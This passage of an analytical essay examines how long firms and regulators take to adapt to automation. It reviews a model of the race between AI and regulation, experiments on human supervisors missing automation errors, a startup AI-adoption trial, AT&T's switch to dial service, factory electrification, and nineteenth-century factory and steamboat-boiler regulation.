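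*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, introduces a model that gives a timeline in years for the race between AI and regulation. The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model has two S-shaped curves, one for the spread of the technology and one for the share of it that rules cover. The area between the curves while technology is ahead is the "social burden".

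In Kim's model, the rules start 1.67 years after the launch of ChatGPT, when the European Union's AI Act entered into force, and their coverage rises from 10% to 90% over the next two years. Starting a year earlier reduces the burden by 64.2%, while halving the rollout time reduces it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that early action matters about twice as much as quick implementation, and suggests that governments begin with guidelines or other soft law instead of waiting for a perfect statute.

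The ratio follows almost entirely from how Kim draws the curves. The burden is roughly the distance in years between their midpoints, about a year and a half. Starting a year earlier moves the midpoint of the rules by a full year and removes about two thirds of that distance. Shortening the rollout by a year moves the midpoint by only half a year and removes about one third. These simple estimates are close to both of Kim's results.

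The size of the burden depends on the technology curve, which rests on weak assumptions. Kim bases the curve's growth rate on the computing power used to train AI models, which the paper takes to double every six months, and assumes that this growth translates almost fully into effects on society. But a firm can double the computing power behind a model without any more insurers using the model. Kim also places the midpoint of the technology's spread at one year, with no data to support the choice. If the midpoint were five years and everything else stayed the same, coverage by rules would stay ahead of the technology throughout and the burden would be zero.

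The comparison also treats a hurried rule as equal to a good one, and assumes that a half-implemented rule gives half the protection. A year saved in implementation shortens the adaptation lag as much as a year saved at the start. Non-binding guidelines would not end the response lag. Kim acknowledges much of this and describes the percentages as illustrations of a structure rather than predictions. The model has no variable for span, so a chatbot that drafts letters and a system that stops payments would produce the same curve.

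## Experiments on supervisors and on firms

The chain model assumes that the person at the end of a process catches every mistake made along the way. Human-factors researchers have tested assumptions like this for decades by putting people in a simulator, giving them more or less automation, and then making the automation fail. Because the researchers decide how much automation each person gets, the speed at which a technology spreads cannot explain the results. Economists have also begun to run experiments on whole firms, though with less control over what the firms automate.

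### Eighteen experiments on supervision

Someone who only watches a machine may lose track of what it is doing or get out of practice at the work by hand. If the machine fails, that person may take over late or badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments on it, from fields such as aviation and process control. The participants were students in all but four. To compare the experiments, the analysts ranked systems by how automated they were. A system ranked higher if it automated a later function (choosing actions rather than analysing information, say), did more of the work within a function, or covered more functions. The ranking therefore mixes span with how far each function is automated.

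The rank correlation for each experiment is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it has no overall tendency to rise or fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand, after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
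| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, routine performance improved, but people did worse when they had to take over. The results for workload and situation awareness are less certain. The workload result was not statistically significant by the meta-analysis's own threshold, and situation awareness fell in only five of the 11 experiments. The correlations record only the direction of an effect, so they don't distinguish a slightly clumsy takeover from a disastrous one.

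In six experiments, some participants had software that only analysed information, while others had software that also chose or recommended an action. More automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The analysts concluded that the losses appear mainly when software goes beyond analysing information and also chooses or recommends an action.

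Their explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to understand the situation. An insurance adjuster who sees a repair estimate and a fraud score still has to decide whether to pay, and she may notice that the two conflict. If the software also recommends paying, she can agree without forming a view. This explanation fits psychologists' finding that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what someone tells them.

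However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011), studied people who were short of sleep. In the other, the loss in performance appeared at a different point.

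### A space capsule with a faulty valve

For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system regulated oxygen, cabin pressure and three other conditions by itself until a valve or sensor failed. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

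The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14.

| Group | What the software did | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Everything |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | Chose the actions and carried them out |
| Recommendation | Named the fault and listed the actions | Carried out the actions |
| Full aid | Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out | Confirmed the plan once, before the software acted |

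All groups worked by hand for the first of five 40-minute blocks. Three groups then had their software for three blocks and worked by hand again for the last. The software diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong. The researchers had warned the students that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

While the software was right, the three groups that used it ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% of the time in the manual group. Students with the full aid took 21 seconds to order it, compared with 28 in the other two aided groups, and were better at keeping the oxygen level in range.

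In the last block, students who had used the diagnosis or recommendation software kept the oxygen steadier than they had in the first block, presumably because they had practised. Students who had used the full aid kept it slightly less steady than at the start, though they were as good as before at finding faults. Manzey and colleagues call these signs of skill loss weak. The results also don't match the meta-analysis's conclusion, because the recommendation group, whose software chose the actions, did about as well as the diagnosis group. The loss appeared only in the group whose software also carried out the actions, and it affected the skill those students had stopped practising.

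The wrong diagnosis misled many more people. Of the 42 students with software, 18 accepted it, while only one of the 14 in the manual group misjudged the same fault. The share who accepted it was 43% in the diagnosis group, 50% in the recommendation group and 36% in the full-aid group. These results show no sign that a wider span of automation made people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, but with only 14 students per group, the experiment could detect only a very large difference.

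Of the 18 students who missed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect it. But the 18 as a group spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the mistake. An auditor who looked only at which screens the 11 had opened would have thought their checks were complete. A claims office could have the same problem if it uses a record that a manager opened each file as proof of human review.

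The insurance example needed a figure for the share of faults that a final checker misses, and these students missed 43%. Software that is right 90% of the time at each of the four steps gets about 34% of its attempts wrong, so a checker with the students' miss rate would let through a fault in about 15% of all attempts. Because the software redoes the claims that the checker rejects, about 18% of finished claims would be faulty. But this checker would see a fault in about every third result, and would probably stay more alert than the students, who saw 18 correct diagnoses before their first wrong one. The students' error rate is a better guide to how often checkers miss rare faults in reliable software.

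### Where the loss begins

Some experiments do find a difference between automating analysis and automating choice, at least in how people respond when the automation is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots did worse when either aid gave wrong information, and the drop was larger with the aid that made recommendations. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a military command task.

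*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) tested automation of one of the four functions at a time in a simulated air traffic control task. Some of the 40 participants worked without automation. The others did significantly better during periods when software gathered information than during periods when it made decisions. They also did better when the computer suggested switching the automation on than when it imposed the switch. Because each participant had at most one automated function, the experiment compares the functions individually but doesn't test the effect of combining them.

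Lorenz and colleagues found contrary evidence using essentially the same capsule simulation as the Berlin group. They compared software that recommended actions with software that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated version took over better after a breakdown, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues note that the veto deadline put the groups under different time pressure and that practice effects were strong. Still, the result suggests that a wide span of automation need not make people passive if the arrangement gives them a reason to check the software's work.

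How people use the time that automation frees probably matters as well. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis of driving studies, found that drivers using either system who turned to other tasks were less aware of the traffic than drivers without automation. A driver using cruise control still has to watch the road, while a highly automated car makes it possible to stop watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the later literature on partly automated cars as mixed. In Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, workers spend their freed time on the remaining tasks, but in a car the remaining task is supervision, and some drivers use the time for something else.

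Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these laboratory findings transfer to real control rooms. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave too unpredictably for designers to deduce from laboratory data how people will perform. They would rather derive principles from observing complex work. Their objection applies even more strongly to a benefits agency or a bank, where a mistake may take months to surface and several departments share supervision.

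The experiments are therefore fair evidence that a longer span can weaken a supervisor's ability to step in, but only weak evidence that this begins at any particular point. They don't show how long a regulator needs to adapt. The capsule experiment measured reactions in seconds and skill loss over an afternoon, and its participants worked alone, with no budget to manage or law to change.

### Approving each step or only the outcome

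An AI agent carries out a task of several steps with little human help. A company that uses one can require a person to approve each step or only the final result. It is hard to find published experiments that randomly assign people to these two arrangements and count the errors that get through.

The capsule experiment comes closest. Students in the recommendation group carried out each action themselves, while those in the full-aid group approved the whole plan at once. But they approved it before the software acted, which is safer than approving an outcome afterwards. The full-aid group also checked less thoroughly when checking was hard. Confirming the most complex diagnoses required trying a control action and watching how the system responded, and many students in this group skipped that step. They did look at the easier readings, so the weakness would not have shown up on simple faults.

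Newer experiments with AI agents mostly measure output. *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, an entry in a registry of planned trials, describes a two-day hackathon that randomly gives teams of founders either full AI agents or basic AI assistance. The organisers plan to compare product progress, innovation and strategy. The hackathon could also test oversight, with little extra effort, if they planted a few faults and recorded which teams found them.

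Time pressure may itself worsen people's decisions when they must approve many steps. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a separate article with the same main title as the capsule study, reports two experiments on time pressure. Hurried people made worse decisions, and advice from software reduced the problem only when it came after they had made their own assessment. People and software together mostly did worse than the software alone. An agent that asks people for approval every few seconds could therefore get little useful judgement from them.

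### Training, displays and alarms

Designers can reasonably reply that if supervisors lose awareness or practice, an employer can train them better, show them more of what the software is doing, and sound an alarm when something goes wrong.

Training has the best evidence. In studies that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the software fail tended more to rely on it without proper checks. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures also changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Warnings alone seem to do much less, since every student in the capsule experiment had received one. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included training with simulated failures, so the meta-analysis may overstate the losses among supervisors who have had such training.

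But 11 students had looked at all the necessary evidence and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Teaching them to open more screens would not have helped, because they needed to think about what the readings meant. An employer would have to keep planting faults to test whether supervisors do this, since a supervisor who sees the software succeed for a year may relax again.

The evidence on displays is thinner. Separate studies suggest that a clear picture of an automated process helps people respond when it fails. The meta-analysis found no such effect among its 18 experiments, but that was too few to rule one out.

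An alarm helps only with faults that something can detect. In the capsule, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the student knew to try again. When an insurer underpays the owner of an older car, no warning appears. The claim looks settled, and the customer may not know the right price. The insurer has to create the missing signal, for instance by having an independent adjuster inspect a random sample of cars. It can also occasionally hand some claims back to staff, so that they stay able to judge an estimate.

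### Five hundred startups and one changed workshop

The experiments on supervision show how a person copes with a given arrangement, but not how quickly an organisation will adopt it. The best experimental evidence on the speed of adoption comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), which studied 515 young, fast-growing companies in a global startup programme called the AI Founder Sprint.

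All the companies received the same tools and technical training. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* lists about $25,000 in credits for AI services and partner tools, plus a three-hour technical session each week. The only planned difference was the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 firms in the control group studied general startup practice, such as how to define an ideal customer, while the 255 in the treatment group studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI.

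Several of these case studies showed how to lengthen the span of work that AI handles. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes one about FazeShift, a company that handles unpaid invoices. The conventional process had eight steps, with clerks moving information between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI run the whole sequence and people handle the cases it flagged. Another case study, about the presentation company Gamma, showed one product manager using AI to do work that had needed a team. It also described a new job, writing tests of whether the AI's output made the product better.

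The differences appeared within a ten-week window.

| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more, nearly all internal work such as building products |
| Chance of having won paying customers | 11 percentage points, or 18%, higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less |
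| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm probably gained much less than the average. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that automated classification, compliance checks and bid pricing in one sequence, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the programme. In a group of small firms, a few such successes can raise the average considerably.

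The firms also reported some of the results themselves. According to *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the programme's registry entry, the workshops explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across their firms. Founders who heard this every week may have been keener to report new uses of AI, though it is harder to explain the extra customers this way.

Both groups had the same access to AI, so the gap comes from what founders learned about reorganising, and it opened in weeks. Demirer and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a technology is mainly useful when organisations change around it. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisational change is a bottleneck, but it also suggests that the bottleneck can be easy to remove, at least in a small firm, because a series of one-hour workshops was enough here.

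The experiment counted uses of AI and did not measure span. A company with nine separate uses, each checked by a person, would count as having more uses than a company with one unsupervised chain of eight steps. Kim, Kim and Koning report effects on sales and investment, but not on errors, complaints or who approved what. If some of the startups removed a checkpoint that mattered, ten weeks of revenue figures would probably not show it.

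The firms were unusual too. Their median team had four people, so the founder who reorganised the work was often also the person accountable for it. They had no audit department to consult and no old system to replace. An insurer with thousands of employees could give its managers the same workshops and still spend years negotiating with staff and rewriting software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides a partial comparison. It followed a large software company for two years as the company pressed its developers to double their output with AI, and found that review became the constraint. The study had no control group, and it treats the effects it found as an upper bound for other firms because the company set no limits on its staff's use of AI tools and encouraged them to experiment.

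Companies built around AI may already show lasting changes in authority. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that these companies' hierarchies are half a seniority level flatter than those of comparable firms, although investors value them about as highly. A flatter firm has fewer layers of people who could question a decision on its way up. But this comparison is not an experiment, so AI may not have caused the difference. Founders who like small teams may also be more likely to build on AI.

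## How long firms took to reorganise around earlier machines

The founders in the startup experiment reorganised their work within ten weeks. Firms took decades to reorganise around telephone switches and electric motors, and this history is a main reason to expect slow change from AI. But some of the figures people quote from it measure the time before a technology reaches a country, and others measure the time before a firm can use it profitably or before the last user has it. None of them measures the adaptation lag, which ends only when authority or oversight has changed in practice.

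### Dating a technology's arrival

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country the adoption lag. Few countries recorded their first steamship or telephone, so in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) infer the date of arrival from how use grew later. Leaving out their adjustments for national income, the equation is

log of use = starting level + steady trend + c × log(years since arrival)

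The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. If c is 1, it doubles use between the tenth and twentieth years after arrival, but adds only 10% between the hundredth and hundred-and-tenth. A country whose steam fleet was still growing steeply in 1930 therefore probably got steamships late. Comin and Hobijn estimate the trend and c from American data, apply them to every other country, and solve for the arrival date. For steam and motor merchant ships, they estimate arrival in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag is 25 years.

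Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country is 45 years. In their 2008 working paper, Comin and Hobijn estimated an average of 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so few lags were close to the average. They could use only about two thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs that had enough data. For most of the rest, the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the technology was invented.

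On average, technologies invented a decade later took 4.3 fewer years to arrive after their invention. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration started long before computers.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) of the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

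| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The most recent figures are the weakest. Fink and colleagues report that lags shrank by 0.9% for each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7% afterwards, but the later figure comes from three generations of mobile network. For these, they count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Their abstract also gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which doesn't match their estimates for 3G and 4G.

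Generative AI has the shortest lag. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), it had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the length of the lag depends on the starting date. WIPO dates solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype in 1973, but generative AI from a finished product. Measured from 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, the lag would be more than five years. That is still short, which fits WIPO's explanation that the network and the devices were already in place.

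These lags contain no information about who could approve a technology's use or who answered for its failures. The adoption lag ends roughly where the adaptation lag begins, because a country can't adjust its institutions to cars before it has any. (Genetically modified crops are a partial exception. Developers take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, so oversight comes first and the regulator's work is part of the adoption lag.)

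A long adoption lag may have helped institutions. A country that received cars decades after its neighbours could copy traffic laws that the neighbours had already tried. Generative AI reached almost everyone at once, so few governments can learn from countries that adopted it earlier.

The table also shows that technologies can arrive faster without automating more of the steps from perception to execution. Mobile networks arrived many times faster than electricity, yet they carry messages without interpreting them or acting on them.

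### One task at the telephone exchange

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used archives, newspapers and census data to study how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced its operators. In the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. A caller told the operator which number they wanted, and she connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard.

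| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invents an automatic switch |
| Early 1900s | AT&T tests automatic equipment and finds no real savings or better service |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its local companies to adopt automatic switching in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones enter service in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's telephones are on automatic exchanges |
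| 1940 | 60% are |
| 1978 | AT&T replaces its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

Feigenbaum and Gross treat call switching as one narrow task. The operator heard the request (perception), chose a line (decision) and connected it (execution). The machine took over choosing and connecting, but it couldn't recognise speech, so callers had to turn their requests into digits and dial them.

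Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets from which AT&T billed its customers, looked up numbers, handled emergencies and sorted out failed connections. Long-distance service, pay phones and private office switchboards all relied on them. When AT&T removed operators from local calls, it had to redesign most of these tasks and services.

| Who had to change | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| AT&T's head office and factories | Improve the switches for years, learn to make them in quantity, and persuade sceptical local managers |
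| Telephone exchanges | Rewire or rebuild; find new ways to handle information, emergency calls and monitoring; hire maintenance staff, and temporary operators for the last months; rewrite the cost accounts |
| Makers of customers' equipment | Supply telephones with dials, new numbers and new directories |
| Customers | Learn to dial, or hire secretaries to place their calls |
| Regulators | Approve new rates once costs had moved from wages to equipment |

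One of these changes, which seems trivial in hindsight, was that AT&T put letters beside the digits on the telephone dial. In a city with several exchanges, a telephone number consisted of the name of an exchange and four digits. A caller could say the name to an operator, but couldn't dial it. The letters let callers spell the start of the name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without them.

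They also measured the effect on staff, using the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed to dial service before the 1940 census. They describe the fall in operators as nearly 50%, though their logarithmic estimate works out at about 36%. The number of managers rose by about 9% and the number of inspectors by about 5%. The average manager had 22 workers across the sample, and the change to dial service reduced this by about 13 workers.

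These last numbers are the study's closest measure of oversight. Local offices kept their supervisors and added a few while the workforce under them shrank. However, most of the fall in workers per manager reflects the operators' departure, and a census taken every ten years can't show how soon the new inspectors arrived.

### Where the ninety years went

What is sometimes described as AT&T's ninety-year delay in automating had at least two causes. The first thirty years, from 1889 to 1919, fit the idea that the firm had to reorganise, but the machine also contributed to the delay because it could not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917.

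Immature technology also explains only part of the delay. Small independent companies used Strowger's switches well before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where they couldn't afford an operator at night, and AT&T's engineers inspected several of these installations in 1904. So the switch worked for a company with one small exchange and few other services, but AT&T needed it to work with dozens of exchanges, long-distance lines and a billing department.

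In the remaining 59 years, the main obstacle to automation was the small size of many markets. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for a village with 100 telephones and more than a billion for a city with 45,000. Operators became disproportionately expensive as a network grew, so automatic switching saved the most in big cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample were at least partly automatic, compared with 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. The last exchange to be automated served an island of about 2,000 people.

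By this stage AT&T knew how to reorganise. Its standard procedure was to install the equipment, hand out telephones and directories, teach people to dial, and then connect the wires. Most smaller cities changed over on a single day. Thirty years, not ninety, is therefore an upper estimate of the time a firm needs to reorganise around a machine, and it includes the years spent making the machine good enough.

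The two delays need not carry over equally to AI. AT&T had to put costly equipment into every exchange, while a software company can serve a small office through the same data centre as a large one. AI could therefore spread from the first offices to the last much faster, even if the first reorganisation is just as hard.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this slowed its automation, since regulators set prices that allowed a return on capital, which gave it a reason to buy equipment. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia also opened its first in 1912, and closed its last manual one in 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the delay doesn't seem peculiar to AT&T, but none of the three cases shows how strong competition would have affected the pace.

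Telephone service was not completely mechanised until 1978, later than some observers had expected. A witness at Congressional hearings in 1940 warned that it would happen "in a few years".

### Motors and computers

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a delayed payoff in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the spread of electric motors with the growth of manufacturing productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew much faster during the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened.

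A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place machines where the shafts could reach them and often stacked the work on several floors. Many first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organised. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. But a factory with decades of use left was expensive to abandon, so firms made much of the change only when they built new factories.

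*Computing Productivity* (2003), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, relates growth in computer stock to growth in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as they cost, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to investments in new processes and organisation, which take longer. The study wasn't an experiment, though, and errors in yearly data on computers could explain some of the difference, because such errors matter less over long intervals.

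These hidden investments also distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them from production to redesigning its processes, and output falls by a tenth. The firm appears less productive because its accounts don't count the new process as output. Years later, output rises without any recorded investment to explain it, and the firm appears more productive than it is. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

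The J-curve implies a longer observation lag for anyone who relies on productivity figures. A government that waits for those figures to confirm that a technology matters will see no gain, or even a decline, during the years when firms are changing who does what. The J-curve need not delay evidence of harm, which may come from complaints or accidents.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 to test for a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises. Productivity fell in the short run at firms that adopted industrial AI, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew more strongly over time, but this result covers only firms that survived, so it may overstate the benefits of AI. Among older plants, about a third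 of the losses were associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets. A plant that stops tracking its performance also loses a way to notice faults. The association with management practices is one of the few findings in this literature that connect a productivity lag to weaker internal oversight.

### Whether joint automation removes the obstacle

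Telephone switches and factory motors took over a narrow part of the work, and were slow to bring benefits because so much other work depended on that part. If the delay came from fitting one machine into a process that people otherwise ran, automating all four functions together may avoid it. But if it came from the amount of redesign needed, automating all four may take longer, because it requires more redesign at once.

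Feigenbaum and Gross's model allows for both possibilities. In the model, every activity of the firm, such as billing or directory service, depends on a shared task, which at AT&T was switching. Automating either the activity or the shared task saves a fixed amount, and the firm saves more if the two match, meaning that both are manual or both are automatic. The example below uses invented numbers for a firm with ten activities. Each activity costs 1 before savings, each automation saves 0.10, and a match saves another 0.15.

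| What the firm automates | Running cost of each activity | Investments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0 |
| Switching only | 0.90 | 1 |
| Switching and all ten activities | 0.65 | 11 |

If the firm automates only switching, it pays for the equipment and its running costs rise, because the new switch doesn't fit the manual work around it. Automating everything cuts costs by almost a quarter but requires eleven investments instead of one. The prediction for AI therefore depends on whether one system can replace many separate investments.

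Several facts favour the first prediction. AT&T's engineers had to build semi-mechanical switchboards to pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges. They would not have needed these switchboards if every exchange had changed at once. Operators had also timed and billed calls while connecting them, and someone had to take over that work. A system that also recorded each call and charged for it would not have left that gap. In factories, an electric motor that turned the old shafts brought little benefit until owners changed the rest of the layout.

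The evidence for the second prediction comes mostly from outside the firm. AT&T would have needed new numbers, directories, dialling lessons and approval of rates however much of the exchange it automated. Other organisations had similar trouble. When the US Internal Revenue Service began to process tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it needed a new system for identifying taxpayers and had to move work from local branches to central offices. Shops with barcode scanners needed manufacturers to print codes on their packaging. Feigenbaum and Gross also give cases where redesign was minor and adoption was quick. For example, farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing how they farmed, and they adopted it rapidly wherever it suited local conditions.

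The two sets of facts are compatible if we distinguish links inside a process, which joint automation can remove, from links to people outside it. An insurer whose software handles a claim from photograph to payment no longer needs a form to carry the estimate from the adjuster to the payments clerk. But the insurer still has to deal with garages that dispute its prices, customers who can't take a usable photograph, and banks that query its instructions. On this view, the number of outside parties predicts the delay better than span does. Nobody can test this properly on the historical cases, because none of the machines had a span of four.

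Outside parties differ in how much they can slow a firm down. AT&T could not make dial service work until its customers learned to dial, and it could not change its rates until a regulator agreed. If an insurer can remove its adjusters without its customers' cooperation or anyone's permission, it could reorganise much faster than AT&T did. The first outsiders to notice might be motorists whose claims it underpays.

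## How long public authorities took to regulate earlier machines

After outsiders notice that a machine does harm, a public authority still has to make a rule and enforce it. Three nineteenth-century cases have good enough records to show how long this took: British textile mills, American steamboat boilers, and the brakes and couplers of American trains.

In every case in the table, the observation lag ends with the first serious harm on record, the response lag ends with the first binding national law, and the compliance lag ends when national inspection or penalties took effect and seem to have worked. The last date is a proxy for when practice changed, which is hard to date directly.

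| | British textile mills | American steamboat boilers | American train brakes and couplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1770s | 1807 | By 1831 |
| Serious harm on record | 1784 | 1816 | About 1871 |
| First binding national law | 1802 | 1838 | 1893 |
| Working enforcement | 1833 | 1852 | 1900 |
| Observation lag, years | 5–14 | 9 | About 40 |
| Response lag, years | 18 | 22 | About 22 |
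| Compliance lag, years | 31 | 14 | 7 |
| Total, years | 54–63 | 45 | About 69 |

The response lags are surprisingly close to one another, but three cases are too few to make twenty years a rule.

In these cases, most of the decades that Korinek says steam gave societies to adapt came after serious harm had begun. The adaptation window closed 49 years before British mills had salaried inspectors, 36 years before steamboats had a proper inspection service, and about 29 years before American trains had to have safe couplers. This pattern is partly a result of the table's method, which dates the evidence from the harm. Still, these institutions had decades because the public tolerated the harm, so these cases don't show that slow institutions used to adapt in time.

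### Children in the cotton mills

Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* dates the new spinning machines to the 1770s. In 1784 a fever broke out at the cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the county magistrates asked local physicians to investigate. Hutchins and Harrison (1911) recount in *A History of Factory Legislation* that the doctors couldn't find the fever's origin but concluded that crowding and long hours had made it worse, and recommended a shorter day, especially for children under 14. The same year, the magistrates decided to stop approving pauper apprenticeships in mills where children had to work at night or for more than ten hours a day.

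The response lag was less than a year for some children in one county, but 18 years for Parliament. Its Act of 1802 limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, phased out their night work by 1804, and told local justices to appoint two visitors to inspect the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that many counties had appointed visitors at first, but that appointments had declined, the visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still did.

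The Act also covered a shrinking share of the children in the mills. Early mills ran on water power and were often remote, so their owners brought in apprentices and housed them. Steam power let owners build in towns and hire local children. The Act did not protect these children, because Parliament had written it for apprentices. A magistrate who had looked into 29 mills around Bolton told the Lords committee that 20 had no apprentices.

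The 1819 Act covered all children in cotton mills, but magistrates could order an inspection only after two witnesses had sworn that a mill was breaking the law. A further Act in 1831 had no enforcement procedure, according to UK Parliament. In 1833 Parliament created four inspectors, who could enter any mill by day or night, question people on oath and make binding regulations. Parliament conceded in the same Act (reproduced in Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833*) that justices had not properly carried out the 1802 inspection provisions, and that mills had evaded the law partly because nobody was specifically responsible for enforcing it.

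Four inspectors covered the whole United Kingdom, and they could not easily establish a child's age. The Act relied on a surgeon to certify that a child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old. Innes writes only that if factory law ever became enforceable, it did so in 1833. The end date in the table may therefore be too early.

### Why the first boiler law failed

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. In June 1816 the boiler of the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded most of the crew, some fatally. Philadelphia's city council asked a panel for advice the following year, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The panel recommended testing every boiler and fitting two safety valves, which release steam before the pressure bursts the boiler. One valve was to be locked so that no one could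 hold it shut. In 1831 a railway fireman in South Carolina reportedly held a valve shut because the noise annoyed him, and the explosion killed him. Pennsylvania's legislature ignored the panel, and Congress did not require both measures until 1852, 35 years after the council asked for advice.

In 1824 the Supreme Court ruled in *Gibbons v. Ogden* that Congress could regulate shipping between states. That year the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour, and the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines. Its members knew almost nothing about boilers, and the proposal died. Several states passed inspection laws from 1826 onwards, but these covered only journeys within a state.

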